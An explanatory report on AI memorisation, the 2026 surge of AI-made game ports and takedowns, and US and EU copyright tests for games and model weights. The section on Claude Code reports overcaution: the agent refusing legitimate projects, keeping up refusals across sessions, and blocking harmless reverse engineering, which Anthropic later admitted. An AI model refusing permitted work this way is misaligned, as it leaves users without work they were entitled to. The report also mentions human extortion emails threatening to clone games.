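A positive membership test doesn't show that a model can reproduce the work. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 items that their test ranked most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. None of the 713 was extractable in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing one copy.

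A model can also complete a sequence word for word when that exact sequence was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected sequences it could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Deleting partial matches as well reduced this to about 1%. Most of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates and shorter fragments left in the data, or from predictable text such as counting. The model had to supply only 25 tokens instead of the usual 50, which made predictable text more likely to pass the test.

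Long extracts are therefore still strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept them as proof of training if the prompt reveals little of the extract and many other continuations were plausible. But as with the *Quake* routine, an extract may not show which copy the model trained on unless it repeats something unique to one copy, such as a spelling mistake in a fan transcript.

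## AI-made copies of existing games in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, hobbyists using coding agents began releasing working copies of commercial games almost every day. Most were ports, meaning versions for a machine or web browser that the publisher doesn't support. Parker traces the surge to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September.

Many of the model's ports built on source code that volunteers had spent years reconstructing. TechSpot also credits better tools, such as static recompilers, which translate a game's machine code into a form that runs on a different system. A single recompiler can make a whole console's library available for porting.

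Other models could do this work too. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that made decompilation easy. The community was decomp.dev, where volunteers shared tools and followed each other's progress. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced on 15 October that the site was closing. Encounter complained that people were copying volunteers' unfinished projects, having AI complete them, and rushing out ports that barely worked.

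By then the ports included recent console games. *The Vibe-Coders Have Come For Nintendo, And Obviously This Won’t End Well* (Parker, 2026) described Claude-assisted PC versions of Nintendo games. A PC port of *Bloodborne*, a PlayStation game, also spread widely that month. According to GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games*, the port's credits showed that Claude had worked on nearly every part.

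### Takedown notices

Publishers responded with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material. Sites usually comply without waiting for a court, so a removal doesn't prove infringement. Notices can also be wrong, like the one Microsoft filed against the block-building game *Allumeria*.

In *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft*, Parker (2026) reports hundreds of notices within about four weeks, many over games by small studios. The code-hosting site GitHub keeps a public archive that includes notices over open-source versions of *Slay the Spire 2* (6 October), *RimWorld* (12 October) and *Celeste* (14 October). Epic Games acted against a browser version of *Fortnite* on 10 October, and Microsoft sent several notices over browser versions of *Minecraft*, *Call of Duty* and *Halo*.

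The largest removals involved *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which came out for PlayStation 5 and Xbox on 19 November without a PC version. Its publisher, Take-Two, said stolen files from the Xbox version were circulating a day later. On 21 November, an unofficial PC port called Leonida appeared on GitHub. Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 3,007 repositories after Take-Two's notice of 24 November. More than 2,900 of them were forks, or copies made by other users, so the total reflects Leonida's popularity rather than the number of separate ports. Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down* reports that the project's Discord chat server, which reportedly had nearly 180,000 members, also disappeared.

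Leonida reportedly contained no game files and asked users to supply their own from the Xbox version. Take-Two called this wording deliberately misleading, arguing that the timing showed which files the project meant. It also said the repository itself copied the game's expression. 2game.info's *GTA VIの非公式PC移植をGitHubが一斉停止 Take-Twoの通知で3,007件* (2026) notes that these are Take-Two's claims, not a court's findings. The article also reports four notices from 18 November against ports of *Grand Theft Auto V*.

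The removals didn't stop the ports. On 1 December, Take-Two sent eleven more notices, ten of them over PC versions of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Together, the notices affected more than 7,855 repositories, including forks. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two* found many similar projects still online.

### Publishers, small studios and Valve

Many players saw the copies as deserved punishment for an industry that had embraced AI. Parker more narrowly accuses Microsoft and Epic of hypocrisy. Microsoft sells the AI assistant Copilot, and Epic launched a new version of its store application four days after its *Fortnite* notice. Parker describes that version as vibe-coded, meaning that AI wrote it from plain-language instructions.

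The charge is partly fair if a company defends training on other people's work without permission and then objects when an AI tool copies its own. But using AI to write a launcher doesn't entitle anyone else to republish *Fortnite*. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has also criticised the practices of early AI companies. Parker stresses that *Slay the Spire 2*, *RimWorld* and *Celeste* contain no generative AI, so the charge doesn't apply to their makers.

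Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, turned the accusation on the AI companies. GamesRadar+'s *Ahead of GTA 6, Take-Two CEO calls out Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes him as calling it "ironic" to "stomp on someone else's IP". Luke Dicken, who led Take-Two's AI research until April, told Parker that AI companies were making the problem look bigger by selling their models' work below cost. He still expected the problem to last, and thought publishers would respond with more intrusive copy protection.

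Small studios, by contrast, worried that someone would copy their unfinished games. Digital Sun, the studio behind *Moonlighter*, cancelled the public playtest of its next game, *ReVamp*, and planned a limited test on Discord instead. It feared that someone would reverse-engineer the test version and publish a clone first, according to PC Gamer's *Moonlighter studio won't host a public playtest of its next game*. The developers of *Spookitchen*, a Korean cooking game, withdrew their demo for a similar reason.

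Some developers received emails threatening to clone their game and release the copy first unless they paid. Output Lag's *Valve won’t ban AI-made games* (2026) lists three games whose developers reported such demands: *Dragon's Chronicles*, *Iron Pilgrim* and *Circusar*. The demand over *Dragon's Chronicles* was for $200 in Steam items.

Valve, which runs Steam, the main store for PC games, took questions from Korean developers on 27 October. *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones* (Lee, 2026) reports that Valve's Tom Giardino hadn't heard of the extortion emails. He considered them mainly a matter for the police but asked developers to report them. He said Valve didn't want to dictate which tools developers use, and advised them to build a community and keep adding features that a copyist can't easily match. That advice suits games already on sale better than unreleased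 ones, because a clone of an unreleased game could reach players first.

On 30 November, Valve cancelled February's Next Fest, a regular Steam event for demos of upcoming games. It blamed a surge in submissions that had delayed its reviews. Plunkett (2026), in *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*, criticises the company for not naming AI as the cause. He is probably right that AI caused the surge, but the surge doesn't show how many of the new games copy existing ones.

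### Anthropic's rule in Claude Code

Around 27 October, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed that it had a new instruction not to make "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name. The instruction still allowed original games, including new entries in a familiar genre and projects based on a user's own material. Parreno (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* that the instruction came from Anthropic's servers and that users had no setting to turn it off.

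Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change on 30 October. He explained that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because its usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property (quoted in Takahashi, 2026, *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*). Osmani also asked users to contact him if Claude refused to work on something of their own.

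*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Anthropic's support bot said the policy allowed no exceptions, so the owner appealed and asked for a way to verify professional work. Another user replied that unless the clients held the rights, the work was no different from any other unofficial port. The objection is fair because buying a copy of a board game doesn't transfer its copyright.

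In this case, Claude began refusing only after the developer asked it whether the new rule affected the projects. It kept refusing in new sessions on the same code, and another user suggested that the project's saved notes or history were causing the later refusals.

Some users also reported being blocked from harmless reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. The game rule may not have caused all of these blocks, since Anthropic's separate safeguards against cyberattacks had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game.

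Anthropic soon revised the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported on 5 November that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the same genre when asked for a copy. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had resisted projects it should have built. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a comparable rule for its agents.

The rule covers every recreation of a specific game, whether the agent recalls the code, copies it from files or writes it from a description, so it is not evidence that Claude has memorised any games.

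### What the agents had to work from

A port is evidence about training data only if the agent couldn't have got the material elsewhere. For most of these copies, the public accounts don't give the inputs in enough detail to tell:

| Copy | What is known about the inputs |
|---|---|
| *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) | The shipped program, which a team of 17 agents rebuilt |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PC | Leaked console versions, according to Take-Two |
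| *Grand Theft Auto V* ports | One project distributed the game's own files, according to Take-Two |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, *RimWorld*, *Celeste* | Not reported, but open-source versions of closed games suggest decompiled code |
| *Halo*, *Minecraft* and *Call of Duty* in a browser | Not reported; volunteers had already done much of the work of decompiling the first *Halo* |
| *Fortnite* in a browser | Not reported; one post called it a "recreation", which could mean newly written code |
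| *Bloodborne* and Nintendo games on PC | Not reported in detail; any true recompilation starts from the shipped program |
| Clones of small studios' games | No source code, according to Koebler; probably demos, videos or descriptions |

If an agent had the game's shipped files, those files are enough to explain the copy. The agent may also have used something it learned about the game in training, but the finished port isn't evidence that it did.

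*Grand Theft Auto VI* is the clearest case. No model available on 21 November could have trained on files that leaked the day before, so Leonida couldn't have relied on memorised code from them. Only *Take-Two schakelt AI-gemaakte GTA 6-pc-port uit met duizenden DMCA-verzoeken* (Frumberto, 2026) describes the port as AI-made, but the conclusion is the same if people wrote it. However, a model could in principle have memorised older code if the new game reuses parts of the *Grand Theft Auto V* source, which leaked in 2023.

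Memorisation is more plausible for *Celeste*, because its developers published the code that controls the main character years ago. An agent could have recalled that code, read it on the web or recovered similar code from the game itself. *Celeste* is written in C#, and compiled C# programs keep most of their original function names unless the developer hides them. Function names that match the original are therefore weak evidence of memorisation in a *Celeste* port.

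Parker (2026), in *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned*, reports that the makers of one clone of *Needle In A Haystack Simulator* accused another clone of being "byte-for-byte identical" to theirs. If that is literally true of the art or the compiled program, someone almost certainly copied the files, because a model that redrew the art or rewrote the code would introduce differences. Anyone with both games could check by comparing the files. If the developers only meant that the games look and play alike, the second clone's code could still be newly written.

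Clones of unreleased games are also poor evidence of memorisation. Training data is unlikely to include these games, but an agent could take apart the compiled program in a demo or work from a video of someone playing. Withdrawing the demo rules out the first method and makes the second harder, so the studios' caution makes sense even if no model has memorised their work.

### Repeating a port without the files

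To find out whether an agent relied on the files or on memory, a tester could give it the same task twice, once with the shipped game and once without it. Neither run would have internet access, and the instructions would differ only in their references to the files. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of the autumn's ports.

If an agent successfully ports *RimWorld* with the game's files but writes only a generic colony game without them, the port depended on the files. If the agent instead reproduces long passages of the original code or text without the files, and the prompt didn't contain those passages, they came from the model's weights. A game that only plays like *RimWorld* would not be evidence that the model had memorized the original code or text.

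As a control, the tester could run the same comparison on a game released after the model's training data ends. *Grand Theft Auto VI* would work for any model already available at its launch, but a smaller game would be far easier to test.

The second run has to start on a clean machine. The Conflict Simulations case suggests that an agent can pick up information from a project's notes or history, and a forgotten folder of decompiled code would spoil the test in the same way. If Claude Code declines to recreate *RimWorld* because of Anthropic's rule, the refusal doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 memorised the game.

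## Telling imitation of a style from copying

Copyright doesn't protect the idea behind *Needle In A Haystack Simulator*, so anyone may make a clone, and Parker counted at least fourteen on Steam. But NoGlyph, the studio behind one clone, complained about a rival clone. NoGlyph's lead developer reported that 39 methods (named blocks of code) in the rival game matched NoGlyph's byte for byte. The rival game also contained one of NoGlyph's error messages, which referred to a graphics program that the rival game doesn't have. If this is accurate, the rival studio copied material that copyright protects.

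Rules, genre conventions and a general look are free to use, while copyright can protect well-defined characters and particular art, text and code. The line is hard to draw because players experience a game's rules through its pictures and sounds. A falling block in *Tetris* is part of the rules, but someone also chose its colour, shading and the way it turns. Wolfson (2012), in *Tetris Holding, LLC et al v. Xio Interactive*, quotes an appeal judge's 1960 remark that decisions about where ideas end must "inevitably be ad hoc".

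### How US courts compare two works

A copyright owner first has to show that the defendant copied the work, since copyright allows two people to make the same thing independently. The usual evidence is that the defendant had access to the original and produced something similar. For a generative model, access normally means that the work was in the training data or that a user supplied it. A match too close to be a coincidence is also strong evidence of copying.

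The court then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, starting with ideas and rules. It also removes expression that has merged with an idea because there are few or no other ways to express it, and *scènes à faire*, the stock elements of a genre. In a 2005 case about golf games, the court treated clubs, sand traps and wind meters as standard, and protected the display only against virtually identical copying.

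For computer programs, most courts use a version of the procedure from a 1992 case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. They break the original program into levels, from its general purpose down to its details, filter out the unprotected material at each level, and compare the rest with the allegedly infringing program.

Finally, courts ask whether the two works are substantially similar, meaning that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. They commonly judge this by how an ordinary person would see the works, and some refer to the works' "total concept and feel". This approach is hard to combine with filtering out unprotected elements, because an ordinary player can't ignore a game's rules while judging how similar it feels.

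### Tetris and Triple Town

In 2009 Xio Interactive released *Mino*, an iPhone game modelled on *Tetris*. Xio admitted that it had downloaded *Tetris* and deliberately copied it, so the case depended only on what it had taken. The company had researched copyright law first and concluded that it could copy anything connected to a rule or function.

Judge Freda Wolfson rejected that argument. She accepted that anyone may make a game in which players rotate falling pieces to complete horizontal lines. But Xio had also copied the style and movement of the seven pieces, the playing field of 10 by 20 squares, the faint outline that shows where a piece will land, and the way blocks fill the screen when the game ends. Xio's own expert agreed that a designer could create the pieces and board in an almost unlimited number of ways. Wolfson gave the example of Nintendo's *Dr. Mario*, which has similar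 rules but uses pills and viruses instead of bricks.

The result depends on how broadly a court describes the idea. Four joined squares can form only seven pieces if players may rotate them but not flip them over. If the idea is a game played with four-square pieces, the set of shapes follows from the idea, and anyone should be free to use it. Wolfson instead described the idea as fitting differently shaped pieces together, which leaves countless alternatives to those seven.

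Xio hadn't copied the source code or exact images of *Tetris*, so someone who searched *Mino* only for *Tetris* files would have missed the infringement. Similarly, a model could produce an infringing game screen without having memorised any file from the original game.

The second case, *Spry Fox v. LOLApps*, concerned *Triple Town*, a game in which players match three objects to create a more advanced one. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Spry Fox's Triple Town triumph sees studio pick up Yeti Town IP*, its maker, Spry Fox, had approached the company 6waves about publishing the game and given 6waves access to a private test version. 6waves then released *Yeti Town*, which played in the same way. In September 2012, a court in Washington state considered whether Spry Fox's complaint was strong enough to proceed.

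Much of what 6waves took was free to use. Goldman's *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons* lists points, coins, hints in the margins and an in-game shop among the standard elements. The court gave the dialogue boxes only "thin" protection, which probably prevents little more than word-for-word copying. It also thought the six-by-six grid was probably functional, because the game would be trivial on a much smaller grid and pointless on a much larger one.

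The court was more troubled by the combination of theme, setting and sequence of objects. *Triple Town* progresses from grass to bushes, trees and huts, while *Yeti Town* progresses from saplings to trees, tents and shacks. The court wrote, "A snowfield is not so different from a meadow", and noted that bears and yetis are both wild creatures. It allowed the case to continue, but the companies settled before any court made a final decision on infringement, and Spry Fox took over the rights to *Yeti Town*.

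Patent Arcade's *Case Update* notes that this view of the grid is hard to reconcile with the *Tetris* ruling, in which the exact size of the field counted as expression. How closely each copier followed the original may explain part of the difference. In *Tetris*, Wolfson said that elements such as the field's dimensions might not be infringement on their own, but they supported her finding because the two games looked almost identical.

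Goldman finds the Spry Fox ruling confusing because the court removed most of the claimed elements and then let the claim proceed. The criticism is reasonable, because if a meadow and a snowfield are similar enough to support a claim, copyright comes close to protecting a type of setting. But copyright can still protect a distinctive combination of unprotectable parts, and the court hadn't yet heard the evidence.

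Someone who copies a game's rules can avoid liability by giving them a new theme. The law firm FKKS contrasts *Tetris* with *DaVinci v. Ziko* (2016), in which the defendant did this with a card game and escaped liability.

### Where European law differs

EU copyright law doesn't protect ideas either, and in 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that copyright in a program doesn't cover what the program does. But EU law compares works differently. In two furniture cases in December 2025, the court asked whether the later product recognisably reproduced creative elements of the original, and rejected a shared overall impression as the test. A European court would therefore have to identify the creative elements that *Mino* took instead of relying on how similar the games felt.

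EU law also has an exception for pastiche, which can allow some open imitation of earlier works. In the US, a defendant would have to rely on the more general defence of fair use.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model, GPT-5-nano, can apply European criteria. The model was consistent when two works were very similar or very different, but less reliable in borderline cases. Its scores varied most for characters and pastiche, where human experts also disagree. The researchers designed the test pairs themselves to be typical examples, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether a lawyer or court would agree with the model.

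### Why characters are the awkward case

The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that image generators are more likely to infringe the copyright in a character than in an ordinary picture. He calls this the Snoopy problem and argues that the more abstractly copyright protects something, the more likely a model is to copy it.

Copyright in a character effectively covers a set of features that recur across many pictures, while copyright in a photograph covers only that photograph. In a case about the Batmobile, a US appeals court asked whether the character had a physical form, kept consistent and identifiable traits, and was especially distinctive.

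A model tends to learn those traits during training. If thousands of different pictures are captioned "Snoopy", the pose and background vary but the white body, black ears and large nose stay the same, so the model learns to associate the name with those features. It can then draw Snoopy in a new scene without having stored any single picture, and the drawing may still infringe copyright.

Sag gave Stable Diffusion the caption of a photograph of orange macaroons, and asked both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney for a particular Salvador Dalí painting. Neither model came close to the originals, but both easily produced Snoopy on his red doghouse and a winking Mickey Mouse. Sag judged only a handful of examples by eye, but the larger experiments on game characters described earlier support the same conclusion. The problem extends beyond characters. Midjourney closely reproduced Banksy's girl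 with a red balloon even when the prompt didn't name the artist, probably because so many versions of the picture exist.

Users often asked early image generators to imitate Greg Rutkowski, an artist known for fantasy scenes in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Sag thinks it would be hard to justify giving Rutkowski copyright in his style, although he accepts that thousands of imitations can harm an artist by crowding the artist's own work out of search results.

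The argument is practical for a game publisher because the owner of a character doesn't have to identify which picture the model copied, and the court can disregard differences in the rest of the scene. But not every figure in a game qualifies. FKKS gives Guile from *Street Fighter* as an example of a protected character, and says the protection covers creative details such as his "sonic boom" attack. A 1988 ruling on a karate game, however, treated the fighters as stock elements. A knight in plain armour would probably be closer to the karate fighters.

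### Measures of style and measures of copying

Two different pictures by the same artist should score high on a style measure but low on a copy detector, which should give a high score only when one picture reuses part of another. A high style score is therefore not evidence of copying, and it may not even identify the right artist.

The most common style measure is the Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD, which compares pictures as lists of numbers, like the copy detector SSCD. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested it on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For each artist, he calculated:

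gap = w − c

Here w is the median similarity between the artist's own works, and c is the highest median similarity between those works and any other artist's. A negative gap means that the artist's works are typically more similar to another artist's than to each other.

The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Kawanabe Kyōsai's works, for example, had a median similarity of 0.449 to each other, but 0.534 to those of Tōshūsai Sharaku, another Japanese artist. Frochte then had four image models imitate eight of the artists. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 images when the gap was positive, but for only 1 of 92 when it was negative.

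Some individual results are uncertain because the collection had only 10 to 27 works per artist. When Frochte chose each artist's closest rival using some of the works and tested the gap on the others, only 11 of the 20 stayed negative in most trials. The general warning still applies to games, because screenshots of two platform games for the same console might resemble each other more than different levels of one game do. Before using a style score, a tester should calculate the gap for the game in question, with similar games as the rivals.

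The choice of measure also matters. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) compared five image measures and found that they respond to different aspects of style, such as texture and colour, artistic movement, subject, or composition. The paper emphasises that the average distance from one measure was eleven times that from another, but this means little because the measures use different scales. Its advice to decide which aspect of style to measure is sound.

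These scores also do not reliably match human opinion. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared three common measures with people's judgments of pictures redrawn in a new style. All three were weakly related to those judgments, and one tended to give higher scores to pictures that people rated lower.

Copy detectors have trouble with partial copies. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) pasted parts of 100 images into other pictures. Its own measure averaged 0.51 when half of the picture was copied and 0.27 when a quarter was, while SSCD and another existing measure gave less consistent results. Pasted pieces are fairly easy to detect, however, and a copied background that a model has redrawn with small changes may be harder to catch.

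*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) studied pictures in which a model reuses a background or layout but changes other parts. An automatic check based on matching edges often missed copying that was obvious to a person. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) relied on human judges in its experiments on characters because earlier work found that distance measures miss some obvious cases and that AI models that look at the pictures raise false alarms.

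*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a detector that combines measures of local detail, overall meaning and texture, and uses a second threshold to try to distinguish copied style from copied content. Like other similarity scores, the detector's score needs a baseline from independent works.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sets a baseline by comparing human artists with each other. It scores each human picture by its similarity to the closest other human work in the same style, then uses the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold, so 1% of the human pictures exceed it. If 30 of 300 generated pictures exceeded the threshold, the model would be producing close matches ten times as often as the human artists. For a game, the baseline should come from independently made games in the same genre and style. Even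 then, a high rate would justify inspecting the matches but would not prove infringement.

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate the legal test. One AI model describes the elements of two pictures, and another removes those that copyright doesn't protect. Three more debate how similar the remaining elements are, for up to five rounds, and a final model gives a score.

The system performed about as well as the best existing methods. The main test used 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had scored from 0 to 5 for similarity, and counted every pair with a score of 4 or more as infringing. The test measures how well the system agrees with people's judgments of similarity, and gives little evidence of whether the filtering step would satisfy a court. Liu and colleagues also tested characters and artworks, but they chose the infringing and non-infringing examples by hand,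 so borderline cases may have been rare.

### Allumeria

*Allumeria* is a building and exploration game set in a world of blocks, much like *Minecraft*. In February 2026, Steam removed it after receiving a copyright notice on behalf of Microsoft, which owns *Minecraft*. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft has revoked the DMCA takedown*, the notice alleged that the game used *Minecraft* content, "including but not limited to gameplay and assets". It cited one *Allumeria* screenshot alongside one from *Minecraft* and identified no specific similarity beyond the blocks.

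The notice looks weak under the legal test. *Allumeria*'s developer had obviously seen *Minecraft*, but copyright doesn't protect a game's rules or the general idea of a world made of blocks, which the earlier game *Infiniminer* also used. Only the claim about assets could clearly have succeeded, and TechIssuesToday reports that the textures and code were original. Windows Central's *Allumeria Steam demo reinstated after Microsoft's DMCA over Minecraft-related “infringement” is rescinded* also found no textures that appeared to come directly from *Minecraft*.

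Microsoft withdrew the notice on 11 February, and Steam restored the game. Craig reports in *Microsoft briefly pulls Minecraft-like indie "Allumeria" from Steam before reversing DMCA takedown* that this took roughly 24 hours and came after an executive at Mojang, *Minecraft*'s developer, said the company was investigating. *Allumeria*'s developer didn't have to file a formal objection. The withdrawal isn't a legal ruling, but it and the lack of any identified copied asset make this a fairly clear false positive.

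The developer suspected that Tracer.AI, an automated enforcement service, had flagged the screenshot. If software did flag it, the software probably reacted to a look that many games share. Outsiders don't know how the service works, so they can't tell whether the detector, the threshold or the human review was at fault.

A similar dispute followed in August. Luanti (2026), a free platform for making block games, reported that Google had removed its Android app after Tracer.AI filed a notice for Microsoft, alleging that the app used *Minecraft* assets without specifying which ones. Luanti responded by publishing a picture of every texture in the app, which doesn't include any games. It also filed a counter-notice, having successfully appealed against a similar notice in 2023. Comparing those textures with *Minecraft*'s would be a much better test for copying than comparing screenshots.

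### Five outputs for one game

Suppose a studio has made a platform game about a badger in a brass diving helmet, with watercolour backgrounds. The game was in a model's training data. A tester prompts the model without supplying any of the game's files and gets five outputs:

| Output | Style measure | Copy detector | Likely result under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pixel-art platform game about a frog | Low score | No match | No infringement, because only the genre is shared |
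| A new town in the same watercolour style | High score | No match | Probably no infringement |
| The badger riding a bicycle in a new scene | Depends on how the model drew it | Probably no match | Probably infringing if the badger is distinctive enough |
| The game's cover picture with new colours and a fox instead of the badger | Depends on the new colours | May find the match | Probably infringing if the original composition and details remain |
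| A tree-bark texture identical to the game's file | Tells the tester little | Match | Infringing if the texture is original enough and the studio owns it |

The results in the last column assume that the defendant can't show fair use. The badger on the bicycle would be a legal risk but not evidence that the model had memorised any picture. The altered cover could be evidence of memorisation, but the tester would need to show that the shared details aren't standard for covers in the genre. Replacing the badger with a fox wouldn't necessarily avoid infringement, just as replacing bears with yetis didn't end the case over *Triple Town*.

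The identical texture is the best evidence of memorisation, provided it's too detailed to match by chance. It still may not show that the game was the source. Many studios buy textures from shared libraries, and if this one did, the model could have learned the bark from the library or from any other game that uses the same texture.

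## Legal arguments on whether a model contains a copy

If a model outputs a game's tree-bark texture, that output is legally a copy. Lawyers disagree about whether the model's weights were already a copy of the texture or only held information that the model used to make one when prompted.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an image model on a game's sprites and puts it online. If the weights count as a copy, everyone who downloads the file makes another copy, even if nobody generates a sprite, and a court could order the hobbyist to destroy the file. If only outputs count, downloading the file doesn't copy the sprites, and a copy is made only when someone uses the model to generate one. Copying works to assemble the training data is a separate act, and Lemley and Cooper report that most of the hundred or more pending AI copyright suits are about training.

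### The case that weights can be a copy

Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in fixed form, so that someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann take this to mean that whether an object is a copy depends on what people can get out of it. A film ripped from a disc to a hard drive, at lower resolution and in another file format, is still a copy of the film. By the same reasoning, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, even though nobody can identify which parameters store the work.

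The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains a copy by proposing a lawsuit against toothpick makers. With a precise enough measurement and a suitable code for turning lengths into text, a person could "find" any newspaper article in a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the measuring instructions would already contain the article. They argue that a model is different because most things can't be extracted from it. If it continues an article beyond the end of the prompt, the additional text must have come from the weights.

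The Act also covers methods of reproduction "now known or later developed". Cooper and Grimmelmann compare memorised works to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, which were copies of their texts even before scanners and machine learning made them readable. On this view, a failed extraction test doesn't settle whether a model is a copy. The view is consistent but awkward for a court, which can only rule on the evidence it has. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that judges will have to fall back on burdens of proof.

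Cooper and Grimmelmann don't claim that every such copy is illegal. They think fair use is a better reason to excuse a model than denying that it is a copy. A US appeals court allowed Google, as fair use, to store complete scans of books and show users only snippets.

### The case against inferring a copy from extraction

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that weights encode information about the training data but deny that extraction proves the weights are a copy. They argue that PDF and MP3 files count as copies because ordinary software turns them back into the work. An encrypted PDF holds the same information but arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. They consider extraction closer to recovering a deleted file than to opening a PDF, because it takes effort and some knowledge of what was there. For example, the testers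 who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* used other passages of the book as prompts.

They also compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but that doesn't mean the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper answer that those experiments need a separate program to turn the scan into a picture, while in extraction the model itself produces the text. Their answer is convincing, particularly since control tests on new novels show that a prompt from a book isn't enough to produce the next passage. It is a weaker reply to the encrypted PDF example, where the information is assumed to be present and the question is whether anyone can get it out.

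Haviv and colleagues also argue that the person who writes an extraction prompt may be responsible for the copy in the output. US courts generally require a deliberate act for direct infringement. In a 2008 case about Cablevision's remote video recorders, the court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the recording, not the company. But this argument works better for outputs than for weights. Cablevision's system made no lasting recording until a subscriber asked for one, whereas the developer's training put any copy in the model's weights before the user arrived.

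The paper is more convincing when it warns against using memorisation as a measure of infringement. Models memorise some generic material, such as a stock mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts. They can also infringe without memorising anything, by drawing a protected character in a new scene. Lemley and Cooper think the paper overstates how much memorised material is generic, given how many novels researchers have extracted.

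### Works that come out only some of the time

Lemley and Cooper take a position between these two. They expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is fairly easy. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier essay, and Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

The closest precedents for the argument that a model contains a copy come from video games, which, like models, produce different output each time. In *Stern v. Kaufman* (1982), the court held that a game's display was fixed because many of its sights and sounds recur whenever someone plays. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold new levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's art but specified which art the game should show, and the court held that they infringed. In both cases, the art was already stored in the game.

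*No Man's Sky*, which generates planets by formula as players reach them, is more like a generative model. Lemley and Cooper think a court would say that an unvisited planet isn't fixed in the game. But the game calculates each planet from a starting number that never changes, so every player who goes there finds the same planet. Lemley and Cooper treat that kind of repeatability in models as a sign of a stored copy, which makes the example less helpful than it looks.

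The table applies their approach to works that a model trained on:

| How the work comes out | Example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| From one short prompt, with the same result each time | The first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B | The model contains a copy |
| In fragments, but reliably | Many less heavily memorised books | The model probably contains a copy of those parts |
| By chance, after hundreds or thousands of attempts | A passage that only random sampling finds | Probably no copy |
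| Not at all, even after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* from the same model | No copy |

The tester's choice of decoding method could change which row applies, and therefore the legal answer, even when the passage's probability stays the same. Random sampling will produce a passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing about once in 1,000 attempts, which looks like the third row. But if every other continuation is far less likely, a beam search may return the same passage on every run, which would put it in the second row.

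That is a weakness in the approach because, as the example of the scrolls suggests, the weights don't change when someone invents a better search method. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that their answer is unsatisfying and would prefer a law based only on outputs. They doubt that US courts could adopt one without stretching current law, because a copy can infringe even if nobody ever sees it. They cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company copied Sega's programs to learn how to make compatible cartridges. The court counted those working copies as copies but excused them as fair use. A court could excuse a model's copies in the same way, or treat a copy that is very hard to extract as too trivial to count.

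### Two rulings from Munich

A German court has gone furthest in treating weights as copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, and ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have matched them by coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law.

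EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court held that this exception didn't cover the lyrics, because keeping them in a finished model serves no further analysis.

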